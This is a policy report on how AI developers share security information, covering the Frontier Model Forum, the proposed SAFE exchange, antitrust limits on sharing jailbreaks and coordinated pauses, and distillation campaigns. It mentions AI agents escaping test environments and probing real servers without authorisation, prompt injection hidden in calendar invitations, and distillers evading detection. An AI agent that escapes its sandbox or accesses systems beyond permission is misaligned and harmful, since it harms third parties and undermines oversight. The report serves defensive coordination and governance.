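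The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. When Meserole described the existing channels to Congress in June 2026, he mentioned the established ISACs but no AI-ISAC. He advised lawmakers to help existing channels handle information about frontier models before creating new ones. This advice suits the Forum, which runs one of those channels, but a start-up outside the Forum would benefit more from an AI-ISAC with open membership.

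MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an AI incident sharing scheme in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE passes anonymised accounts to participating organisations. Anonymity protects companies that would be embarrassed to report openly, but outsiders cannot easily judge how useful the accounts are. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, which any developer can use to plan tests.

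The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is easier to join. Sponsors fund it, and CoSAI says technical participation is free and open to all developers. Its working groups write guidance on supply chains, risk management and the design of AI agents, including a June 2025 paper on six security controls for the AI supply chain. CoSAI also publishes its working drafts. For a start-up without a security team, a good checklist may prevent more security problems than frequent jailbreak reports. But because CoSAI works in public, it is not a suitable place to disclose an attack that nobody can yet block.

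### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation now runs it. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on August 4.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could observe the exchange but not control it.

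Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission or breaches confidential information, and when an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses.

A start-up might test a coding agent in what its engineers believe is a sealed simulation, then discover on a Monday that the agent has logged in to a real company's server. Under the draft, they would tell that company as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report by Friday, the fourth business day. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. The engineers would also have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. They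 would have to report the incident even if they had honestly believed the server was simulated.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across such reports and recommend controls. It might also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that any company could use. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. He likened the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and can log everything it does, to a flight recorder.

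SAFE's deadlines and public accounts make it closer to incident reporting than to the Forum's voluntary exchange, although no law would require companies to join. The Forum has warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports. Under SAFE's draft, companies would submit an initial report and then an update on repairs months later, which partly avoids this problem.

SAFE would also lack a formal safe harbour, a rule protecting companies from legal consequences when they report. The start-up would be putting its own mistake in writing, perhaps while the other company's lawyers considered a claim. In August, before anyone had to file a report, Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share.

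The Alliance's membership is a bigger weakness. By October 2026, its website listed more than 100 companies, including Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, and hundreds more were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, according to Tech.eu. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not among them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked real targets during tests that summer, so SAFE would lack direct reports from two companies with very relevant experience. Businesses that use their models could still report what they see.

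Amazon has joined the Alliance, according to a Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft therefore belong to both the Alliance and the Forum, though the Forum's agreement presumably prevents them from passing on what they learn in the Forum. SpaceXAI may also belong to the Alliance. Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists it among about 35 founding partners, but relies on a social media post.

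So far the Alliance has mainly produced tools rather than warnings. ITmedia reports that Mistral has released a safety classifier, a small model that detects harmful text and images, which anyone may download and adapt. Microsoft's contributions include PyRIT, a program that predates the Alliance and runs simulated attacks on AI systems. These tools help a small developer test and defend its model, but they don't provide information about recent attacks on its competitors.

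Tech.eu also asked whether members would share with competitors. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford admitted that companies would always weigh sharing against their own interests, and said success depended on the participants. Nvidia's own interests include selling chips across the industry, releasing open-weight models and, by Weatherford's account, getting ahead of the debate about regulating AI.

### How wide should the circle be?

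Wider sharing would protect more people, because an attack on a member's model may also work on an outsider's. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* notes that reported information could also help developers prepare for emergencies. A start-up that knew how OpenAI's agents had escaped could check its own test environment and decide in advance who would shut it down.

The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter. The letter asked governments to share intelligence and asked frontier developers to provide funding, training and hands-on support, but it specified no amounts.

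Sharing an attack with more companies makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company holding a working jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it, an invented figure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six companies, 45% with 30, and 91% with 120, which was roughly the Alliance's size in August.

Whether to warn another developer depends on how much the warning would help it, as well as on the added risk of a leak. Suppose a leak would cost everyone a total of $50 million and a start-up would save $3 million by hearing about the flaw. If the start-up is as careful as the six companies, including it adds about $0.9 million to the expected cost of a leak, so it should be told. If it has a 10% chance of leaking the warning, including it adds about $4.4 million, so it should not be told.

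Waiting until the six companies have repaired their models can make it worthwhile to tell even the careless start-up. A leak might then cost only $10 million, so telling the start-up would add about $0.9 million in expected cost but could save $3 million. The start-up would remain exposed during the wait, so the delay should be short.

The Forum warns that too much sharing buries participants in reports without context or clear relevance. Granted AI describes a similar problem in open-source software, where maintainers, many of them volunteers, received more reports from automated AI tools than they could check. If 120 members of SAFE each reported two near misses a month, somebody would have to read 240 reports a month. Krell nevertheless expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails seldom makes the news. SAFE proposes a central staff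 that would read all the reports and pass on only the patterns, but that staff would need funding.

Tiered access can limit both leaks and noise. Working attacks might go only to companies with proven security, while a larger group gets a description and a suggested defence, and the public gets a summary once the flaws are fixed. Dziemian and colleagues released the attacks from their contest roughly this way.

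A sanitised summary leaves out the working prompts and the name of the company that found the flaw. It might say that agents follow instructions hidden in calendar invitations and that developers should test for this. That is enough for a skilled team to build its own test, but a ten-person start-up may not have the time. A clever attacker could also learn from the summary.

A testing service might be a better option for small developers. The Forum or a government institute could run attack prompts against a developer's model and report which defences failed, without sharing the prompts themselves. The Forum has said that it wants to host safety tools for the wider industry, and this would be a good one to host. The service would need money and staff, and developers would have to trust it with their unreleased models.

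For now, access depends heavily on the kind of developer. The table leaves out published threat reports, CoSAI's guidance and MITRE's public catalogue, which anyone can use.

| Kind of developer | The Forum's private channel | US government testers | Open Secure AI Alliance, and SAFE if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | Closed, and behind other frontier companies in any pilot | No known agreement with CAISI, but they may apply to the NIST AI Consortium | Open after vetting |
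| SpaceXAI | Closed, but an obvious candidate for a pilot | Agreement with CAISI announced in May 2026 | Reportedly a founding partner |
| Developers of open-weight models | Closed unless they are members, as Meta is | Depends on the company: Google and OpenAI have agreements, while Meta is not among the five | Open after vetting; Mistral belongs |
| Companies outside the US | Closed; no rule excludes them, but Chinese developers have little prospect of joining | None among the five developers with CAISI agreements | Open after vetting, which may exclude some |

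## Does antitrust law stop developers from sharing?

American antitrust law probably allows one developer to share a jailbreak with another, but probably forbids them from agreeing on when to release their models. Much of what developers might want to tell each other falls between these two cases, and whether it is legal to share depends on details that a lawyer has to check. Legal caution seems to have prevented some conversations, but commercial incentives are probably a bigger reason that companies don't share ordinary jailbreaks.

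### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show an agreement, though an informal understanding between two competitors is enough. Section 1 therefore does not apply to a company that holds back a model on its own initiative, even if a rival then decides to do the same.

A court must also decide how closely to examine the agreement. As Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are usually illegal per se (in themselves). The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement caused harm, and the defendants cannot justify it by its benefits. For example, if two AI companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, they could not defend the agreement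 by arguing that it let them both afford the testing.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They compare competition under the agreement with what it would be otherwise, and ask whether the agreement makes the companies more able or more inclined to raise prices or to cut output, quality or innovation. If it does, they weigh that harm against any benefits to competition. This takes a lot of evidence and often years, so a company that has obeyed the law can still spend a lot of money proving it.

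Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court observed that even an exchange of price data can make a market more competitive. But rivals who know each other's plans can also stop competing hard without formally agreeing to. A court therefore looks at what the companies exchanged, how detailed and recent it was, and why they exchanged it, so sharing next quarter's prices is much riskier than sharing last year's costs.

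Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case, and only two of them are federal agencies.

| Who can sue | What they can do | What a reassuring federal statement is worth against them |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Bring civil cases and, alone among the four, criminal ones | It shows the department's present intentions, which may change |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Bring civil cases | It shows the commission's present intentions, which may change |
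| State attorneys general | Sue under federal law for their residents, or under their own state's law | They may take a different view |
| Businesses and individuals | Sue for three times their loss, often as a group | They can ignore it, though a court may find it persuasive |

Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. If a court found that several developers had unlawfully delayed a product and that the delay had cost customers $200 million, the developers would owe three times that amount, or $600 million.

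### A jailbreak, a test result and a delay

The legal risk depends largely on how much an exchange reveals or settles about what each company will sell and when. In the earlier example, a tester at Forum member A found prompts that get A's model to write working attack code. If A sends the prompts to member B, B learns how to attack a model and how to defend its own, but nothing about A's prices, customers or plans. The two companies also have no obvious way to use the prompts to charge more.

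A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to this exchange, and A and B would probably win. The covering email creates more antitrust risk than the jailbreak. An engineer might mention in it that A's biggest customer found the problem, or that A will postpone its next model until someone has fixed it, and a lawyer would delete both remarks.

Sharing the result of a dangerous-capability test is harder to judge. Suppose developer A discovers that a model it has not yet released gives substantial help with biological weapons, and warns developer B. B needs to know, because it may be training a similar model. But B also learns about a product it will soon compete with, and can guess that A will release it late. B might then slow its own launch or spend less on it, without any agreement with A.

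A could leave out dates and benchmark scores, or ask an outside tester to pass on only the danger and how to detect it. A could also wait until it has released the model, but by then B might have released one with the same ability. Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, but notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer commercially sensitive information from it. Mondaq likewise treats talk about model capabilities as more competitively sensitive than talk about threats and vulnerabilities.

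Now suppose A and B agree that neither will release a model with this ability until both have a working safeguard. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat this agreement between competitors to keep products off the market as a limit on output and condemn it per se. The court might hesitate, because in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* the Supreme Court allowed for a fuller inquiry when judges have little experience with a type of arrangement, and no judge has much experience with this one.

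Even under the rule of reason, safety would be an awkward defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. A and B would have to explain why their argument was different, and could say that the people at risk from a biological weapon are mostly not their customers and cannot protect themselves by buying from someone else. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable for that reason, but few general counsels would want to risk a test case.

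The design of a delay matters too. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. They describe four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. With no agreement, there is little antitrust risk.
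- The developers sign a contract to stop. This carries the highest risk.
- Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- A law requires them to stop. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The promises, notifications and compliance checks that make a pause likely to hold are also good evidence of an agreement. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new private lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. The suit will not reassure in-house lawyers, but it is little guide to the legal risk of sharing a jailbreak, because the allegation concerns the pace of development.

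Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition, but it allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A 2023 regulation also exempts many joint research agreements in advance. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. Private suits are less of a threat in Europe because claimants can recover their losses but not triple that amount. But the European Commission can impose very large fines, and an agreement to delay models would be risky there too.

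### What the agencies have told companies

The Justice Department has previously approved exchanges of technical information between competitors. In 1998 it told two groups of companies that it had no objection to their sharing ways to repair the Year 2000 bug. In October 2000 it gave a similar answer to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that wanted energy companies to exchange information on security weaknesses and, eventually, on attacks in progress.

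EPRI had promised that the participants would not discuss prices or recommend suppliers. The department also relied on a rule against discussing future product innovation. AI developers can easily share jailbreak reports without breaking such a rule, but warning each other about what an unreleased model can do comes close to breaking it.

In April 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* extended this reasoning to every industry. The agencies wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their main examples were signatures that identify malicious software and the internet addresses behind an attack. They explained that such information is technical and that sharing it seems unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce output. They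 added that each case depends on its facts, and that companies using security as a cover for fixing prices could still face action.

The statement fits some AI risks better than others. The agencies cited a definition of a cyber threat that centres on unauthorised access to computer systems and interference with them. That definition easily covers hidden instructions that make an AI agent leak a company's files. It fits less well when a paying customer persuades a chatbot to explain nerve agents, because the customer has not broken into anything, at least in the ordinary sense. A dangerous-capability test may involve no attacker. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market policy group, told the agencies in May that their statement does not adequately cover jailbreaks and data poisoning. Still, the agencies' reasons for tolerating the exchange of malware signatures apply almost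 as well to jailbreaks.

Until the end of 2024, the agencies also had broader guidance. Their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, from 2000, described how they would analyse joint projects in any industry. The guidelines also set out "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market. A project involving six of the largest AI developers would probably not have qualified.

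On December 11, 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them, partly because the text did not address newer technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies made clear that the 2014 statement remained in effect. But much of its method comes from the guidelines, which it quotes at length, so a lawyer who relies on the statement today is relying partly on guidance the agencies have withdrawn.

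In February 2026 the agencies opened a public consultation on new guidance. Just Security lists comments from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Law Reform Institute and others urging the agencies to cover AI security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for explicit safe harbours, partly because it hopes voluntary industry work will reduce the need for regulation. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

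In September Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official then in charge of antitrust, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to address AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* also reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He said no developer had asked for a meeting.

The Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI on December 3, but it was not the update Woodward had mentioned. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes the memo as a reminder of companies' existing legal obligations and of the department's readiness to prosecute misconduct. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the agencies have replaced the 2000 guidelines or revised the 2014 statement.

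New guidance would tell companies what the agencies intend, and a judge hearing a private suit might find it persuasive. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a later administration could withdraw it, as the agencies did with earlier guidance in 2024. Congress gave some exchanges of cyber threat information firmer protection in the 2015 Act.

### Why the existing procedures are a poor fit

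A company that is unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as EPRI did. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The first answer describes only its present intentions. The FTC's advisory opinions serve much the same purpose. Just Security reports that both procedures often take months, whereas an engineer who finds a serious jailbreak wants to warn other companies within a week.

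A company does not need a new letter for every jailbreak, which weakens this objection. EPRI's letter covered a continuing programme, including planned exchanges about live attacks. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year negotiating its agreement, probably long enough to ask for a letter on the whole arrangement. Felstead suggests that one reason not to ask is that the department might decline to state its intentions, leaving the companies more exposed than before.

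Waiting months for a letter matters more when the partner or the type of information is new. A start-up that finds a flaw in a supplier's model has no standing arrangement with the supplier's competitors, and it could not have requested a letter about a flaw it did not yet know about.

The other existing tool is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and broadened in 1993. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the agencies of their venture, they can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. They may also recover their legal fees if someone sues them and loses.

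The act's definition of a joint venture covers a good deal of security work, including testing, experiments, and the collection and exchange of research information. Felstead thinks the act would probably protect developers that design red-teaming methods together or exchange technical benchmarks. But the guarantee applies to a person "making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture, and an engineer who phones a counterpart at another company has no such contract. The Forum's signed agreement is much closer to one, so its members might be able to use the act for exchanges they have planned in advance.

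The act would not help A and B with their delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or distributes a product. Holland & Knight says the act only partly protects agreements on the pace of AI development. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the act to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to particular dangers.

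### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

Companies were asking for clearer rules well before the arguments of 2026. In June 2023, Anthropic suggested to a US government agency that regulators issue guidance on what safety coordination antitrust law permits. Just Security calls antitrust fears "a central factor" in deterring cooperation. It reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often say in-house lawyers' worries about antitrust are a main reason developers don't cooperate more.

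This is plausible but impossible to check, and the article promotes legislation. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would be unlikely to allow any significant cooperation between ordinary employees. In March 2025, all six Forum members signed their agreement, although the government had provided neither guidance nor a safe harbour. The agreement created a formal channel, so the prediction may still hold for informal contact between engineers.

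Meserole gave Congress more specific evidence. He said the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Commercial secrecy explains this less well, because every member loses when an outsider copies its model and would gain from a joint defence. Meserole was asking Congress for clearer law, so he had a reason to stress the problem. But he was testifying in public about his own members' discussions, so his account deserves more weight than anonymous complaints about lawyers.

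Other actions by the companies suggest that antitrust law is not the main obstacle. They signed the Forum's agreement about three months after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, when the law had, if anything, become less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model for defensive security work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes a warning that this coalition "risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act", a risk Anthropic evidently thought worth taking.

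By mid-September, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies had no antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed out that companies in other industries, such as aviation, have long helped each other with safety. Two days later, Woodward said that nobody had asked his office for a meeting, which may suggest that the companies didn't consider antitrust law their greatest problem.

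Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Such an agreement carries serious legal risk. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's earlier request as one for a narrow waiver to coordinate on safety measures. Neither request shows that companies need an exemption to report a jailbreak.

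Several people who have enforced antitrust law think it doesn't stop developers from sharing information about security risks. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until the change of administration, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

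The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts a harder question in November: how should the law treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities? Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, and one wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly. The Chamber does not say how many experts replied. But if most of them opposed an exemption even for coordinated releases, the case for one to share jailbreaks looks weak.

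Commercial secrecy explains much of developers' reluctance to share, even without antitrust law. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, which included no antitrust law, firms shared nothing when left to themselves. The joint tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 are harder to interpret. Felstead suggests that the companies may have limited the tests to released models because they feared regulators. Commercial secrecy would explain that limit equally well, and no public evidence shows which reason mattered more.

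SpaceXAI faces the same antitrust law as the Forum's six members, so personal rivalry might help explain why it is outside the Forum, though the evidence for this is slight. When Amodei called on September 12 for the industry to slow down, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both supported him the same day, so their rivalry does not rule out all cooperation.

Some critics suspect that the developers' legal worries are an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Ferguson, the FTC chairman, also doubted their sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Both criticisms concern the companies' wish to coordinate the pace of development. They don't show that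 a lawyer who stops an engineer from emailing a rival is insincere. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding back because of legal concerns or because it would rather not share, and there is no public count of warnings that lawyers have stopped.

Fear of a lawsuit is also more likely to stop a developer that gains little from sharing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer sees one chance in a thousand that sharing a flaw leads to a suit costing $600 million, which makes the expected cost $0.6 million. In the earlier example of five developers, each spent $1 million a year on sharing and saved $12 million, so an additional $0.6 million would not stop any of them. But a company that sends a single warning to a rival and expects nothing back has no savings to offset the risk. Its lawyer will probably say no, because the company loses nothing by withholding the warning.

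Antitrust law is therefore most likely to prevent sharing when a company has little to gain from it, as when a Forum member considers warning a start-up, or when the legal risk is substantial, as with a joint delay. It does not explain well why members would fail to exchange jailbreaks within the Forum, where they have a signed agreement and expect something in return. The agencies could, with little effort, update the 2014 statement to mention jailbreaks and capability tests by name, which would partly test the companies' explanation. If the companies shared no more after the update, they could still cite the risk of private lawsuits, but less convincingly.

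## How far can developers act together against model distillation?

Distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) becomes adversarial when a company does it at scale and in violation of the copied model's terms of use. American developers can probably tell each other how to recognise such a campaign, and each can then block it separately. Agreeing with each other to block a company would carry much more legal risk.

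### How distillation works

In model distillation, a developer uses a strong model, called the teacher, to improve a weaker one, called the student. For example, to make a small model better at repairing code, the developer might send the teacher 50,000 faulty programs and get back a repaired version of each with an explanation. The developer then runs the repaired programs, throws away those that fail, and trains the student on the rest.

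Training raises the probability the student gives to each successive word of the teacher's answers. The usual measure of error for a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave it. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the error falls from about 4.6 to 0.7. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or to write new exercises for the student.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) notes that Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

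American developers object when a competitor uses their models to build a rival product. Their terms of use forbid this, so it is a breach of contract, and Toner thinks it could also count as taking trade secrets. But distillation itself is not illegal, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out. It also cannot copy a whole model. That would require the file of numbers that make up the model, which customers never see.

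The student may learn an ability without the teacher's safeguards. Developers often use separate filters to check requests to a model and its answers, and a student trained on the answers does not acquire those filters. The teacher's refusals appear in the training data only if somebody asks it dangerous questions, and a company trying to copy its coding ability has little reason to ask any.

Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says only that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards. Neither cites a measurement of how often safeguards disappear. The company that trains the copy can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the copy's weights, anyone can remove them.

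### What the companies disclosed in February 2026

Google and OpenAI described distillation campaigns on February 12, and Anthropic followed on February 23. Anthropic, which gave by far the most detail, said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was trying to obtain |
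|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools by AI agents |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from industry partners that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

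OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around the US company's defences. The Hindustan Times report on the memo does not give the number of accounts or exchanges involved.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the attack in real time. Toner's testimony treats this as a disclosure about Chinese firms, but Google named no company and blamed researchers and private firms around the world.

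SpaceXAI, which is outside the Forum, has also accused Chinese companies of distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's April testimony to a House committee.

None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded when TechInformed covered the accusations. Moonshot has since denied that distillation improved its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

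Nobody has published an independent check of Anthropic's counts. The closest is a Reuters review, published by The Straits Times in November, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers who use American models to write answers and code, and companies that build software to automate the process. They show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how many fake accounts any company used.

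The US government backed the accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names the three companies in Anthropic's post, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu).

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory is weaker evidence of this distillation than its confident wording suggests.

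### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of customers might write something similar. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Distillers make the pattern harder to see by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services that resell access to American models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Chinese companies also divide their campaigns among several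 providers and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

Pooling data can reveal such a campaign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a distiller runs 300 accounts at each of four providers, all through the same few proxy servers. Each provider has 1,000 groups of about 300 linked accounts. Ten of these groups belong to distillers and the other 990 to universities, resellers and ordinary businesses, so a provider that picked one of its groups at random would have a 1% chance of finding a distiller.

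Now suppose the four providers compare server addresses. Nine of the distillers' ten groups appear at all four, but so do 50 of the legitimate groups, because some businesses use several companies' models. Distillers therefore account for about 15% of the 59 groups that appear at all four. That would justify a closer look at all 59, but closing all their accounts would hurt far more honest customers than distillers.

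Providers could narrow the list further by comparing other signs. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Providers could exchange many of these signs in coded form, which would let them find matches without seeing each other's customer lists.

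Pooling information would do little to stop a distiller that never opens an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that they struggle to stop companies from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Those people may be ordinary customers whose accounts show nothing unusual.

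### What the Forum's members have shared

In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

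This seems hard to reconcile with Meserole's later remarks to Congress about his members' caution. Just Security quotes him as saying they had not discussed how to counter distillation. His written statement of June 4, 2026 contains his request for guidance but not these remarks. He probably made them while answering questions at that day's hearing, but no readily available transcript confirms the date.

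Both accounts can be true. Bloomberg's sources said that doubts about antitrust law limited even the companies' efforts to detect campaigns. A company can send its rivals a list of suspicious addresses without discussing how its detection software works. The three companies in Bloomberg's report may also share more with each other than the six members share as a group.

Toner's Senate testimony in April supports this. She said that AI companies were sharing some information about distillation under the 2015 Act, and that private conversations suggested their lawyers had advised them to limit what they shared. Her source for the sharing was Bloomberg's report, so she adds independent evidence only about the lawyers' advice. Most likely, members pass on signs of particular campaigns, say little about how they detect them, and leave each company to choose its own response.

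### Detecting, warning and blocking

Two developers, A and B, could cooperate against a distiller in several ways. The legal risks below are inferences from the general rules on agreements between competitors, since no court has ruled on a case like this.

| What A and B do | Example | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detect together | They compare the server addresses and payment patterns behind suspicious accounts | Low, if they leave out prices and information about ordinary customers |
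| Warn each other | A tells B that a proxy network it has just banned may move to B | Fairly low, but higher if A names a customer |
| Block separately | B checks its own records and closes the accounts | Very low, because B has agreed to nothing |
| Block together | They agree that neither will serve a particular company | High, because two rivals are refusing to supply a third |
| Delay together | They agree to hold back a model until both can prevent copying | High, because customers must wait for a product |

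Sharing warnings can turn into joint blocking even without a written agreement. If one developer closed every account that another complained about, without checking its own evidence, a plaintiff could argue that the two had agreed to act together. The developer receiving the warnings would be legally safer if it investigated each one and recorded the reasons for its decision.

Separate decisions also protect customers from shared mistakes. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to flag some legitimate activity. A start-up that sends unusually many requests while testing its own product might lose its account at A. It could move to B if B made its own decision, but a shared blacklist could cut it off from every leading model at once.

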